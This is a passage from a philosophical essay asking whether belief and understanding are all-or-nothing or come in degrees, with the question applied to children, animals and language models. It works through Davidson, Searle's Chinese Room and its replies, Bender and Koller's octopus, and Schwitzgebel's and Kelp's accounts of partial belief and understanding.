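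He warns against assuming that a change in one belief must change all the rest. When a passenger on a plane changes seats, the plane's centre of gravity shifts, and so does everything's position relative to it. But another passenger can restore the centre with a single move. Similarly, Nell can give up a belief about acorns and adjust one or two others, and nearly everything else she believes about cats stays the same.

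Ludwig Wittgenstein combined holism and gradualism in his late notes, *On Certainty*. When we first begin to believe anything, he wrote, we believe a whole system of propositions rather than a single one, and light dawns gradually over the whole. Money works in a similar way. A shell is money only if many people will accept it in exchange for goods, so shells couldn't be money for just one person. But they can become money gradually, as the custom of accepting them spreads from a few families to a whole island.

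The claim that beliefs come only in networks rules out a creature with one fully formed belief and no others, but it allows for a creature with many rudimentary beliefs. Davidson concludes in "The Emergence of Thought" that belief, desire and intention must all emerge together, but they could do so slowly. Sellars's claim that there was a jump has the same weakness. He was probably right that the first framework of concepts had to be a whole of some kind, but it could have been a very sketchy one.

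### The idea of being wrong

A creature can't meet the demand for the concept of belief just by having more beliefs about cats and trees. In Davidson's example, you believe there is a coin in your pocket, empty the pocket, and are surprised to find no coin. He thinks that to be surprised, you must not only lose your earlier belief but also notice the contrast between it and what you now believe, and so come to believe that the earlier belief was false. This is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. Something without beliefs might be startled but could not be surprised. He concludes that anything with beliefs must be capable of surprise about some things.

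"The Problem of Objectivity" adds two cases that don't meet the demand. Davidson denies that an earthworm that eats poison has mistaken the poison for food, because it has done what it was programmed to do. The second case is a robot built to survive in hostile country, which can find energy, defend itself and learn. We might say that it makes mistakes, but only because we built it for a purpose of our own. He adds that a creature could even construct a map of its world without having the idea that it was a map and so might be wrong.

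This gives the all-or-nothing view a threshold that doesn't depend on size. On Davidson's view, a machine that stored a million correctly connected facts about cats and trees would still have no beliefs if it had no idea that any of them could be false. Nothing in Nell's table includes this idea. The belief that a cat can't be in two trees at once comes closest, but a computer could use that rule to delete one entry when another arrived without thinking it had been wrong.

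The step from here to language is much weaker. Davidson compares a lone creature to a man bolted to the ground, who can see in which direction things lie but would need a second position to judge how far away they are. Two creatures that respond to the same thing, and to each other's responses, have something like this second position. Murphy's course notes on *Donald Davidson* give the example of two monkeys that scream at lions. In poor light, one of them responds to a lion as if it were a gazelle, which gives the other an example of a wrong response. Davidson thinks that only language makes such an exchange rich enough to give anyone the idea of objective truth. But he admits that he doesn't know how to prove that the idea can come only from communication, and he offers the comparison in place of an argument.

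This gap matters less to a gradualist than to someone who argues that dogs have beliefs. Even if some animals without language had the idea of being wrong, there might still be a sharp line between creatures that have the idea and creatures that don't.

In a 2002 paper, "Interpreting Autism", Kristin Andrews argues that Davidson's account has to fit the facts about how people develop, although Davidson presents it as something philosophers can work out by reflection. Davidson holds that every speaker must be able to interpret other speakers, yet psychologists have described some autistic people who use language but seem unable to work out what others believe. If these descriptions are right, some speakers are not interpreters, and Andrews argues that this also undermines Davidson's case against thought in animals.

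Much of the evidence comes from false-belief tests. In a version that Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith published in 1985, a doll called Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves. Another doll moves the marble to a box. The experimenter then asks the child where Sally will look when she comes back. Of 20 autistic children, 16 pointed to where the marble really was, although all 20 remembered where Sally had left it. But the other four answered correctly, and failing to predict what a doll will do doesn't show that a child has no concept of belief. Andrews's objection is therefore strong against the claim that all speakers can interpret others. It is weaker against the claim that believers must have some idea of being wrong themselves, because a child who fails the test may still know that she can lose a marble and look in the wrong place.

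Roskies asks how much the concept of belief involves. If it includes what the test measures, then many two- and three-year-olds lack it. Yet they already talk, ask for things and tell us what they think, and hardly anyone would deny that they have beliefs. If having the concept only means grasping that the world can differ from how one takes it to be, then babies seem to have it before they can speak. She argues that a version in between doesn't save Davidson's argument either. On every reading she considers, she thinks that either someone can have beliefs without the concept of belief, or they can have the concept without language.

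In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-old babies watched a toy disappear behind a screen and then saw a second toy join it. When the screen dropped, they looked for longer if there was only one toy than if there were two, so they had evidently expected two. It is harder to say whether they thought they had been wrong. Davidson could say that the babies were startled, and that a long look doesn't show a belief about a belief. But if the long look is enough to show some grasp of error, then a program that forecasts tomorrow's temperature, compares the forecast with the thermometer and corrects itself has some grasp of error too.

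The idea of being wrong may develop in stages. A baby looks longer at an unexpected result. A toddler who finds a box empty searches elsewhere. Later the child says "I thought it was in there", and later still she can predict that Sally will look in the wrong place. Someone who wants a sharp threshold has to choose one of these stages and explain why belief begins there. Davidson says the mistake must be a mistake from the creature's own point of view. This requirement excludes the earthworm, but it doesn't settle whether the toddler with the empty box meets it.

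### No words for half-formed minds

Davidson recognised that such stages are hard to describe. In "The Emergence of Thought", he says that we have many vocabularies for mindless nature and another for thought and action, but that "what we lack is a way of describing what is in between". He thinks we don't have the right words to say what is going on in the head of a child who has only a few words. He suspects that the problem is more than a shortage of terms, and that a full description of how thought emerged may be impossible.

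Dennett noticed much the same gap in 2009 but drew a different conclusion. He thought our lack of everyday words for half-understood half-beliefs sustains the illusion that there is nothing between understanding and not understanding at all.

The lack of a word for half-belief is no reason to deny that half-beliefs exist. Most people have no names for the dozens of shades between blue and green on a paint chart, and they don't conclude that the shades are missing. But the lack of a word is no reason to believe in half-beliefs either, so Dennett needs separate evidence that they exist.

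The two men disagree less than this suggests. Davidson writes of "half-formed minds" and of intermediate steps in a child's development, but he denies that words like "belief" and "desire", in their usual sense, apply at those stages. *Demystifying Davidson* (Hutto and Satne, 2018) quotes a private remark he made in 1991, that whether animals have beliefs doesn't matter in itself, since "one can use words as one pleases". He added that anyone who wants to talk about thought before language has to explain exactly what they have in mind. Bennett and Hacker made a similar demand about Dennett's "sorta".

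Butterfill's lecture slides, *Davidson's Challenge*, treat the missing vocabulary as a reason to develop new conceptual tools. Nell's table suggests a modest tool, which is to describe a child halfway through the removals by listing the conclusions she still draws and those she has stopped drawing. This description is longer than "believes" or "doesn't believe", but it uses only ordinary words.

Davidson also made a start by ranking languages by what their speakers can express. The lowest has only names and simple predicates. If it has three names and two predicates, it has six sentences, and we could translate each as a unit without finding any structure inside it. Adding "and" and "not" makes the number of sentences infinite. The next step, which Davidson calls a leap, adds words like "some" and "all". To make sense of these words, we have to suppose the speaker is attributing properties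 to objects. He thinks a language becomes rich enough at this step for what we associate with thought, although he adds that we needn't be dogmatic about where thought begins.

The leap is another possible threshold that doesn't depend on the number of beliefs. But a child may use "all" correctly about the toys in her box before she can follow a sentence about all animals, so even here she could have part of the ability for a time.

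### Machines that talk

Davidson's examples are mostly creatures without language. For a machine that produces fluent sentences, the question is whether it means anything by them. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which a person questions a computer and a human being through a teleprinter and tries to tell them apart. In "Turing's Test" (1990), Davidson simplifies this to a single hidden object that replies to typed questions in what looks like good English. The questioner has to decide whether it thinks.

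Davidson accepts that thought must lie behind sensible answers, but he points out that the thought may be the programmer's. A programmer who understood English could have given the object rules for connecting words with other words, without connecting any words to things, and the typed conversation would look the same. (John Searle emphasizes a similar gap between rules and meaning.) So Davidson wants the questioner to watch the object dealing with things that both of them can perceive.

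In Davidson's view, thought requires a history of the right sort. Suppose a computer with a camera says "That's a dog" whenever a dog comes into view. If it was built with this ability and has never had anything to do with dogs, Davidson sees no reason to think it means anything by the word. He applies the same requirement to an exact physical copy of himself that lightning accidentally makes out of a rotten log. The copy would match his competence in every respect, and would greet his friends and seem to answer questions in English, but at first it would have no thoughts. If he is right about the copy, no degree of competence could establish comprehension on its own.

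This strict requirement still allows for degrees, because a history can be long or short. Davidson says that a person could come to understand the mind of an artefact, if it had one, by observing it for long enough. In the same essay he says it makes most sense to treat thoughtfulness as a matter of degree, "as it surely is with a developing child".

Davidson never ruled out thinking machines. A companion essay, "Representation and Interpretation", mentions a computer that can tell travellers that a flight leaves Turin for London at 8:30 on Tuesdays. Davidson denies that the computer knows this, because it doesn't know what flights are or where Turin is, and can't place Tuesday among the days of the week. He says it would be easy to put this information into its memory, and possible in principle to put in whatever else it lacked. He thinks a computer could not have a single thought or desire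 without having very many of them.

Language models have closed much of that gap. A current model can explain what a flight is, find Turin on a map and work out that a traveller who arrives on Wednesday has missed Tuesday's plane. It can also say that it was wrong and correct itself. Davidson holds that real communication in language is enough to show that a speaker grasps the difference between what they believe and what is true. So a model that means what it says also has the idea of error, but its apologies are evidence of this only if it means them.

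The remaining question is whether a model has the right history for thought. A model trained only on text has never encountered the cats and trees it talks about, unlike a dog, which has lived among them but can't talk about them. Davidson requires a thought about squid to trace back somehow to actual squid. A model's sentences do, through people who saw squid and wrote about them, and most of us know about squid in much the same way. But we have also handled many other things, such as water and fish, and can connect what we read with those. Davidson says that understanding a language takes many connections between one's words and one's own experience, but he admits that it is unclear exactly what kind of history thinking requires. Many models now work with images and act on computers, which gives them at least some contact with the things they talk about.

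In *Going Whole Hog* (2025), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever use the links between mental states to argue that systems such as ChatGPT have understanding, knowledge, beliefs, desires and intentions, leaving consciousness aside. They start from what any user can observe, for example that the model answers questions and makes suggestions, rather than from a theory of mind or the computations inside the model. They argue that these descriptions are literally true. On their account, answering a question implies knowledge, which implies belief, and making a suggestion is an action, which implies an intention. From such links, they conclude that the model has a full mind.

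When critics object that models make things up and reason badly, Cappelen and Dever reply that people do too. They answer demands for a body or for direct contact with the world by arguing either that models already have what the critic asks for or that thinking doesn't require it. So they would deny that thinking requires the history Davidson considers essential, although they share his belief that mental states depend on one another.

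A critic can accept every link and still question the starting point, that the model answers questions. A timetable website also answers questions in a sense, but few people would conclude that it has beliefs. The links hold for the sense in which a person answers, by saying what she takes to be true. If Cappelen and Dever mean the weaker sense, knowledge doesn't follow. If they mean the stronger one, then whether the model answers questions is already part of the dispute, and a user can't settle it just by looking at the screen. Part of their reply is that we use the same words for the model as for people, and that critics need to give a reason for thinking the words have changed their meaning. Such a reason is easy to give for the timetable, which can only display its answers, but harder to give for a language model, which can explain its answers and draw further conclusions from them.

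The links also don't show that a mind must be whole. If answering implies knowledge, then answering in part should imply knowledge in part, as when Nell tells us where the cat is but can't say what would show that she was wrong. So a gradualist can accept the network that Cappelen and Dever describe and conclude that a language model has each part of it to a small degree. To show that the model has a full mind, Cappelen and Dever need a further argument that its answers are answers in the full sense.

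## The argument that following rules gives no understanding at all

In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle argued that a computer's answers, however good, involve no understanding. He imagined doing a computer's work by hand, in a language he couldn't read, and pointed out that he wouldn't learn a word of it. His argument doesn't depend on the claim that beliefs come in networks or that a mind is all or nothing.

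### The room

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, starts from a program that Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote to answer questions about stories. In one of his examples, a man orders a hamburger, which arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. Did he eat it? The story doesn't say, but anyone who knows about restaurants will answer no. Schank's program could give the same answer, because its designers had supplied it with a description of what usually happens in restaurants. Enthusiasts said that such a program literally understood the story. Searle calls this position strong AI. (He has no objection to weak AI, which only uses computers as a tool for studying the mind.)

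Searle then imagines himself in a locked room. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, with rules in English for matching symbols across the batches by their shapes and for choosing which symbols to hand back. He doesn't know that the first batch is a description of restaurants, the second a story, and the third a set of questions about the story. One rule might be to copy out a shape like a fork if the second batch contains a shape like a tent and the third a shape like a ladder. The rule's author knows that the tent means "burned", the ladder "eat" and the fork "no", but Searle can follow the rule without knowing this.

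The man in the room practises and the programmers improve the rules, until his Chinese answers are as good as a native speaker's. The people outside also give him stories and questions in English, which he answers in the ordinary way, and both sets of answers look equally good to them. But he understands the English stories and nothing of the Chinese ones. When he handles the Chinese, he has everything that a computer running the same program has, so Searle concludes that the computer understands nothing either.

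Searle later set out the argument in three premises, which he repeats in *The Mystery of Consciousness* (1995), a review that discusses Dennett. The first is that programs consist of syntax, or rules for handling symbols by their form. The second is that minds have semantic contents, meaning that thoughts are about things. The third is that syntax by itself is not enough for semantics. It follows that running a program is not enough for having a mind. The Chinese room is meant to support the third premise, since the man in it has all the syntax anyone could give him and gets no meaning from it.

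The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a similar scenario in an earlier Russian story, from 1961. In it, 1,400 mathematics students sit in a stadium and pass binary numbers to their neighbours for four hours. The next day they learn that they have translated a sentence from Portuguese. Turing's human computers, whose work didn't require them to understand arithmetic, are an even earlier example. Unlike Dennett, Searle thinks that no number of such steps adds up to understanding.

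### Searle on degrees of understanding

Searle's critics told him that understanding has many degrees and kinds, and that there is sometimes no plain fact about whether a person understands something. Searle agrees. He understands stories in English, stories in French less well, and stories in German less well still. But he says that his car and his adding machine understand nothing, because "they are not in that line of business", and that a computer's understanding of a story is "zero", whereas his understanding of German is partial.

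So Searle accepts partial comprehension. He also finds it natural to credit apes, monkeys and dogs with mental states, because we can't make sense of their behaviour otherwise and because their bodies are so like ours. His argument allows him to say that a dog understands a little and a small child more. But he denies that running a program adds any understanding, however much computation it involves.

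The all-or-nothing sceptics in Dennett's 2009 paper therefore hold a different position from Searle's, and Dennett could refute them without refuting Searle. Against Searle, he needs the claim that some machines really do partly comprehend, and Searle would reject every example that rests only on a program.

Searle's three premises show at most that a program is not enough by itself for understanding. A recipe is not enough for a cake either, but a kitchen that follows it may also have flour and eggs. To conclude that a computer understands nothing, Searle has to add that its hardware supplies nothing. He thinks that brains produce understanding through their biology, much as plants produce sugar, and that only something with the same causal powers could do it. But he does not say that only living tissue has those powers. He allows that Martians made of different stuff might think, and calls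 this an empirical question. Dennett (1987), in *Fast Thinking*, reports that Searle says the same about silicon chips. The Chinese room thought experiment gives no reason to doubt that chips can do what brain cells do, though there may be other good reasons.

Searle's reply to the computer scientist John McCarthy is a fair warning to gradualists, though. McCarthy wrote that machines as simple as thermostats can have beliefs. Searle replies that if this were literally true, minds would be everywhere, and a theory that implied this could not explain how a mind differs from a liver. Gradualists who attribute slight understanding to every device face this objection, so they would have to limit it to some devices and say which ones.

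### Whether the whole system understands

The most common reply to Searle is that the man doesn't understand Chinese but the whole system does. The system consists of the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols. McCarthy's *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"* (1980) compares the man to Mr Hyde and the process he carries out to Dr Jekyll. McCarthy agrees that Hyde doesn't understand Chinese, but he thinks Jekyll does, as long as the process meets certain other conditions for understanding.

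Searle replies that the man could memorise everything, leave the room and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still understand no Chinese, so Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either. To those who insist that a separate part of the man understands Chinese, Searle replies that the part that understands English knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese part knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the only reason for crediting the Chinese part with understanding is that its answers are right, and whether right answers are enough is the point in dispute. He also notes that his stomach takes something in, processes it and puts something out, yet nobody thinks that it understands.

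Memorising the rules moves the system into the man, but it doesn't show that the system lacks understanding. Something might be true of a process in the man without being true of the man, just as a house's windows are made of glass but the house is not. *Peirce's Revenge on the Chinese Room* (Loginov, Vasilyev and colleagues, 2026) gives a case that supports this. A Chinese speaker's brain cells can no longer signal to each other, so a tiny demon runs between them and delivers every signal exactly as before. The speaker presumably still understands Chinese, even though the demon needn't know any. So if whoever carries out a system's steps doesn't understand Chinese, we can infer little about whether the whole system does.

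This weakens Searle's answer without showing that the room understands. As Loginov and colleagues point out in Searle's defense, the speaker with the demon still sees, acts and remembers, while the room only exchanges symbols.

The systems reply is more plausible if it claims only a little comprehension. Schank's program connects "burned" with "not eaten", and "very pleased" with "eaten". Brandom's parrot has no such connections. Someone who thinks that a sentence's meaning depends partly on its connections to other sentences could say that Schank's program has a small part of the meaning of "burned". For Searle, the rules connect one shape with another, and they would work just as well if the story were about something else. The man's ignorance doesn't settle this disagreement about what meaning is, because both sides agree that he sees only shapes.

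### Adding a camera and arms

Other critics agree that the room doesn't understand, but blame its isolation from the world. They propose putting the computer in a robot with a television camera, arms and legs, so that it can see a hamburger and pick it up. Searle replies that adding a connection with the world already gives up the claim that thinking is only handling symbols. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the arms, but he doesn't know this. He is still only following rules, and understands no more than he did in the room.

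Searle's answer works against anyone who thinks a camera supplies meaning just by sending in more symbols. It is less effective against the claim that the whole robot understands, because the man inside is again only a part. Our own brains also receive only nerve signals from the eyes, and no single brain cell knows where the signals started. Searle would say that the brain turns them into understanding through its causal powers, but his argument would then rest mainly on that claim and not on the man in the robot.

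Searle sets a stricter requirement for understanding than Davidson does. Davidson would count a robot's history of dealing with hamburgers in its favour, but Searle holds that no amount of such contact adds anything to a program's understanding.

### Size and speed

Dennett's best-known reply, in *Consciousness Explained* (1991), is that readers find it obvious that nothing in the room understands because they picture only a man shuffling symbols. They leave out the many layers and the great deal of knowledge about the world that a program would need to hold its own in any conversation. Dennett and Searle had already quarrelled over how much the room contained. Searle had written of the man and "bits of paper", but Dennett and Douglas Hofstadter had quoted him as saying "a few slips of paper". Searle accused them of fabricating the quotation, and in a 1982 letter to The New York Review of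 Books Dennett admitted the mistake but denied that it was deliberate.

The true scale is hard to imagine. In *Fast Thinking*, Dennett cites an estimate by Terrence Sejnowski that the brain carries out about 10¹⁵ operations a second. A man doing one operation a second would need about 32 million years to do what the brain does in one second.

In his 1995 review, Searle takes Dennett's objection to be that nobody could follow the program in practice, and says that this misses the point. Searle argues that when Einstein asked people to imagine a rocket travelling at 90 percent of the speed of light, it didn't matter that nobody could build one. Dennett complained in a letter that Searle had misrepresented him.

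Searle is right that a thought experiment need not be practical. But physicists can calculate what happens on Einstein's rocket, whereas readers of Searle's story have to judge by what seems obvious, which can depend on what they picture. The size of the program therefore matters when we ask whether the whole system understands, but not when we ask whether the man does, since he can tell that he knows no Chinese whether he has ten rules or ten billion.

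The size reply also helps gradualism in a way that the other replies don't. A large, well-organised body of knowledge may be what later machines have and an adding machine lacks. Organisation matters as well as size, because a stored list of replies, like the one in Ned Block's imagined machine, could be enormous and have almost no organisation. Searle would answer that a bigger and better-organised program is still only syntax.

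Dennett thinks speed matters too. Suppose two machines run the same program, but one is made of beer cans and string and is a million times slower. Only the fast one could steer a body through the world, and Dennett is willing to call it a mind, but not the slow one. Speed comes in degrees, and a machine too slow to cross a road might be quick enough to play chess by post. Searle considers this irrelevant because he thinks a robot could steer itself perfectly and have no mental states.

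Dennett also rejects each of Searle's premises as Searle understands them. He argues that a program is not purely formal if the details of how it runs are part of it, and that a program running on a fast enough machine does have meaning, of the kind philosophers call derived intentionality. A shopping list has this kind of meaning because of how people use it. Searle thinks that our thoughts have a deeper kind, which they don't get from anything else. Dennett denies that there is a deeper kind, and Searle replies that this amounts to denying that minds have any contents. If Dennett is right, people and machines have the same kind of meaning and can differ only in how much they have. But anyone who is sure that their own thoughts have meaning in Searle's sense won't accept Dennett's view as a way to avoid Searle's conclusion.

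### An octopus on the telegraph

Searle discussed programs whose rules people had written. A language model instead learns to predict text from a huge number of examples. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about these models in *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), where NLU stands for natural language understanding.

In their story, two English speakers live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that islander's place. It manages small talk, but then the other islander reports that a bear is chasing her and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus can't help, because it has no idea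 what a bear or a stick is.

Bender and Koller's main premise is that meaning connects words with something other than words. According to Loginov and colleagues, this includes what speakers intend and the situations they are talking about. A system trained only on strings of words never encounters these things, so Bender and Koller conclude that it can't learn meaning. This rules out learning even a little meaning from plain text alone. Searle's premise excludes every program, however it is trained, but Bender and Koller's is about training and would not exclude a model that also learned from pictures or from acting in the world. They even allow that exercises which pair a passage with questions about it might teach a model some aspects of meaning, because the pairing adds information about how the texts are related.

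The two stories also end differently. Searle's man never gives a bad answer, while the octopus fails as soon as someone needs practical help. Language models now give plausible advice about bears and sticks. This doesn't refute Bender and Koller, since the models have learned from a huge amount of writing about bears, and the octopus had only overheard two people. But the octopus's failure with the bear can't count against a model that doesn't fail, so the case against such a model has to rest on the premise about meaning.

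### Two worlds with the same statistics

Nissani (2025), in *Large Language Models Understanding*, claims to turn this kind of argument into a "semi-formal proof" that language models understand nothing of what they say. He treats a language as a pair of mappings between a set of concepts K and a set of words W of the same size:

L: K → W and L⁻¹: W → K

A speaker uses the mapping L to put a concept into words, and a listener uses its inverse, L⁻¹, to get from a word back to its concept. People learn the concepts, the words (W) and the mappings together. They also learn how likely each word is to come next in a given context, which Nissani writes as a table of probabilities, P. A language model starts with W and learns only P.

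Now suppose that a second community lives in a completely different world and shares no concepts with the first. Nissani says that it could still have the same number of concepts, the same words and, to a close approximation, the same table P. A toy version needs only three words:

| Word | Meaning for valley people | Meaning for ants | Chance of following "ka" |
|---|---|---|---|
| ka | rain | footstep | 0 |
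| mo | mud | alarm | 0.8 |
| ti | rainbow | crumb | 0.2 |

A model trained on the valley people's texts learns that "mo" follows "ka" eight times in ten. It would learn the same from the ants' texts. Nothing in P determines whether "ka" means rain or a footstep, so Nissani concludes that the model's words have no connection with any concepts.

The argument requires the second world to be possible, which Nissani supports with the principle that whatever exists is possible. But only the first community's concepts and statistics exist, so the principle doesn't show that a wholly different set of concepts could produce the same statistics. The example makes this look easy because it uses only three words. In a real language, everything people say about rain, including that it falls from clouds, fills rivers and spoils picnics, would need a counterpart in what the ants say about footsteps, with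 matching frequencies in every context.

Even if such a world is possible, the conclusion is too strong. The model can't tell rain from footsteps, but it has learned that whatever "ka" stands for leads to talk of "mo" more often than to talk of "ti", which is true in both worlds. If relations between words are any part of meaning, the model has learned that part. The ambiguity would then rule out any grasp of what a word refers to, and therefore full meaning, but it would leave room for partial meaning. To conclude that the model has learned no meaning at all, Nissani has to assume that meaning is only the link between a word and a concept the speaker already has. He also says that current models evidently lack a set of concepts, but people can check that only by looking inside the networks.

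The model's words came from the valley people, not from the ants, and this history, which matters to Davidson, could also settle the ambiguity. Nissani's argument requires the model to be able to tell from the texts where its words came from, but it is unclear why meaning should require that.

His argument is close to one of Searle's. According to a course outline of Searle's "Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?", the premise that syntax is not enough for semantics counts as a logical truth because one system of symbols can have infinitely many interpretations. If the premise rests on that reason, it has the same limit, since a system of symbols can have many possible interpretations and still rule others out.

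### Clues that the man might notice

Loginov and colleagues question Searle's claim that the man in the room understands no Chinese. They use the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's division of signs into icons, which resemble what they stand for; indices, which have a real connection with it; and symbols, which depend on convention. They argue that ordinary conversation uses all three, and that the man would learn something from them.

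The Chinese numerals for one, two and three are one, two and three strokes. If someone outside sends them in and asks what comes next, the man may well guess that the answer is four. The rules then give him the sign for four, which he could not have worked out from its shape, and he has learned a Chinese word. Or suppose a visitor leaves a can of cola on his table and asks, in Chinese, what is in front of him. Whoever wrote the rules couldn't have known about the can, so the room needs a camera, and the man may begin to notice which symbols arrive when someone moves the can. Even in a simple yes-or-no game, he might work out which sign means yes and which means no.

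Loginov and colleagues call what the man in Searle's room would gain partial semantic understanding. It is fragmentary, like an English speaker's recognition of a name or a borrowed word on a page of Greek, but some of the marks now mean something to him. They conclude that Searle must either allow such exchanges, in which case the man understands something, or forbid them, in which case the room can't converse as freely as a person does.

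This is a real difficulty for Searle's story as he tells it, but he has a good answer. He claims that running the program is not enough for understanding, so a single person who runs it and understands nothing would prove him right. It doesn't matter if brighter or more curious people would pick something up, because they could be relying on what they already know about counting and cola cans. Searle can replace himself with someone who never wonders what the shapes are for. To rule out such a person, Loginov and colleagues would have to show that nobody could run a good enough program without learning from it, and their examples show only that many people would learn something.

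They extend the argument to language models with a new room, where a man sees strings of Chinese with the last piece missing and guesses that piece. After an immense number of corrections, he writes fluent Chinese but may still seem to understand none of it. They reply that if he has learned only from strings of symbols, it is doubtful that he could take part in unrestricted conversation, and that if his training also includes what such conversation requires, it is harder to believe that he understands nothing. They don't claim that language models understand. Their premise that free conversation continually reveals bits of meaning is a reason to doubt that there is no understanding at all, but it doesn't show how much there is.

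### If understanding needs consciousness

Dennett suspects that the Chinese Room persuades people because they imagine themselves in the man's place and notice that the experience of grasping a meaning is missing, which has little to do with syntax. He says that Searle's real subject is therefore consciousness, and that Searle never considers whether something could have meaning unconsciously. Searle replied in The New York Review of Books in 1995 that the man doesn't understand Chinese at all, "whether conscious or unconscious".

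Elsewhere, Searle ties understanding closely to consciousness. Loginov and colleagues explain that, in his view, an unconscious mental state makes sense only as one that could become conscious. By 2010 he was saying that the Chinese Room shows a program is not enough for consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the original argument doesn't directly support this change. Someone who rejects the connection could believe that a program understands without being conscious, or that a robot is as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

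The Chinese room example doesn't show that understanding requires consciousness. The man can tell that he doesn't know Chinese because he is aware of what he does and doesn't grasp, but that awareness need not be part of understanding, just as people can have a fever without a thermometer to detect it. Understanding also can't require being conscious of the meaning at the time, because a sleeping translator still understands Chinese. At most, it requires the capacity for conscious thought.

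If understanding requires consciousness, a machine that is not conscious understands nothing, and better answers will not change this unless the machine also becomes conscious. Understanding could still come in degrees among conscious creatures. Searle is presumably no less conscious when he reads German than when he reads French, but he understands less. So how much a creature understands need not depend on how conscious it is, even if it must be conscious to understand anything.

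It also matters whether consciousness has a sharp beginning. If it does, understanding can't begin before that point, although it might start out very slight. If consciousness begins gradually, some creatures or machines may be neither clearly conscious nor clearly unconscious, and it would be equally unclear whether they understand anything. A gradualist could accept either possibility, but would need evidence about consciousness before saying that any machine understands in part. Loginov and colleagues doubt that behaviour alone could provide that evidence. We trust an animal's behaviour partly because its biology is like ours, whereas a machine may be good at passing a test without having the capacity the test is meant to detect.

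## What it means to comprehend in part

Searle says that he partly understands German. Bennett and Hacker accept that a small child can believe, in an attenuated sense, that her father is a doctor. Loginov and colleagues think that the man in the Chinese room would pick up a few fragments of Chinese. All of these people understand something incompletely, but in different ways. When Dennett calls a machine an example of partial comprehension, he could mean any of at least five things:

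- It is a borderline case, so that "understands" neither clearly applies nor clearly fails to apply.
- It has a low degree of something that we have more of.
- It fully understands a smaller subject.
- It has some components of understanding and lacks others.
- It has a different kind of understanding from ours.

Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for another, and they don't all conflict with the all-or-nothing view.

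### Borderline cases

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *In Between* (2001) that people are often in an "in-between state of belief", where it is not quite accurate to say either that they believe something or that they don't. He gives an example from his own life in *The Nature of Belief From a Philosophical Perspective* (2022). At college he knew the surname of his roommate's best friend. Later he couldn't easily recall it but would have recognized it among similar names. Over time he would have recognized it less and less reliably, until he had forgotten it entirely. He says there was no precise moment at which he lost the belief.

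Schwitzgebel thinks that having a belief is like having a personality trait. Someone who believes there is beer in the fridge will typically say so if asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, conclude that there is beer in the house, and feel surprised if she finds none. In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2000), he calls this cluster of tendencies a dispositional stereotype. A person with all these tendencies has the belief and a person with none lacks it, but many people have only some. Joe, for instance, knows his fridge is full of Budweiser but doesn't think Budweiser is beer. He can say exactly what is in the fridge, but he would presumably tell a guest that he had no beer.

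A household assistant program with a camera in the fridge could be in a similar position. Suppose it says there is beer when asked, and adds beer to the shopping list when the last bottle goes. But when asked whether there is any alcohol in the house, it replies that it has no information. It has some of the tendencies and lacks others. If it isn't conscious, it will never have all of them, because Schwitzgebel includes tendencies to have experiences, such as feeling surprised.

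A person can be in between believing something and not believing it without being unsure. Schwitzgebel describes a man who passionately defends the view that men and women are equally intelligent, yet feels surprised when a woman says something intelligent at a meeting. The man doesn't lack confidence in the view, but he acts like a believer only in some ways.

Many philosophers would explain these cases differently, because they think a belief is a representation stored in the mind, which is either there or not. They could say that the surname stayed in Schwitzgebel's memory for years while he got worse at retrieving it. On this view, there was always a fact about whether he still had the name stored, and only the signs of it were mixed. Moore (2023), in *Why beliefs are not dispositional stereotypes*, identifies in-between cases as Schwitzgebel's main argument for his account of belief,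 which Moore rejects.

Even if Schwitzgebel is right, borderline cases give gradualism only weak support. It is unclear whether a hot dog is a sandwich because the word "sandwich" is vague, not because a hot dog has half of some quantity that sandwiches have. Similarly, if it is unclear whether "believes" applies to the fridge program, that may be more because the word is vague than because the program partly believes something.

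### Degrees on one scale

Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, holds that the closer a person comes to an ideal, the better she understands. The ideal depends on what he calls the full account of a thing, such as the planet Earth, which consists of all the truths about it and its place among other things. Someone who knew the full account, and whose beliefs were based on one another in the right way, would understand the thing as well as anyone could.

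Kelp includes the connections between beliefs because knowledge alone can leave a person with almost no understanding. He imagines someone who knows four facts about a piece of blue litmus paper: a drop of some substance turned it red, only acids do this, the substance is an acid, and the paper turned red because the substance is an acid. But this person heard each fact from a different source in a different language and hasn't put them together. Kelp says that this person has little or no understanding, and would gain little by learning more facts in the same way. A chemistry student might know the same four facts and understand much more, because she bases her belief that the substance is an acid on the other facts.

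A database that stores the four facts as separate entries is like the man with the four languages. A program that can derive the third fact from the first two is further along the scale, if we let accurate stored information stand in for knowledge.

Kelp doesn't say how to weigh the amount of knowledge against its connections. Suppose the full account of something contained just ten facts. One woman knows eight of them and connects none, and another knows five and connects all five. Kelp's measure doesn't settle which of them understands better. It clearly ranks one person above another only when she is ahead in one respect and at least level in the other, although the word "distance" suggests a single scale on which any two people could be compared.

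He treats the plain statement that someone understands separately. Whether it is true depends on whether she knows enough for some task, and the task varies with the context. Primary school teachers might say that a pupil understands the geography of Scotland, while a committee choosing a professor of geography would deny it. Wei (2026), in *Better Understanding, Understanding Better*, gives a similar example of a child who says that the Sun's gravity keeps the Earth going round. In a university seminar we might no longer say that the child understands why the Earth orbits the Sun, but we wouldn't mean that she has no understanding at all. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Plato and Aristotle had an exceptionally demanding standard for understanding, whereas people today apply the word to much lower achievements. So someone who says that a language model doesn't understand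 the law may mean that it falls short of a lawyer's standard, which is a much weaker claim than that it comprehends nothing.

### Smaller subjects, missing components and other kinds

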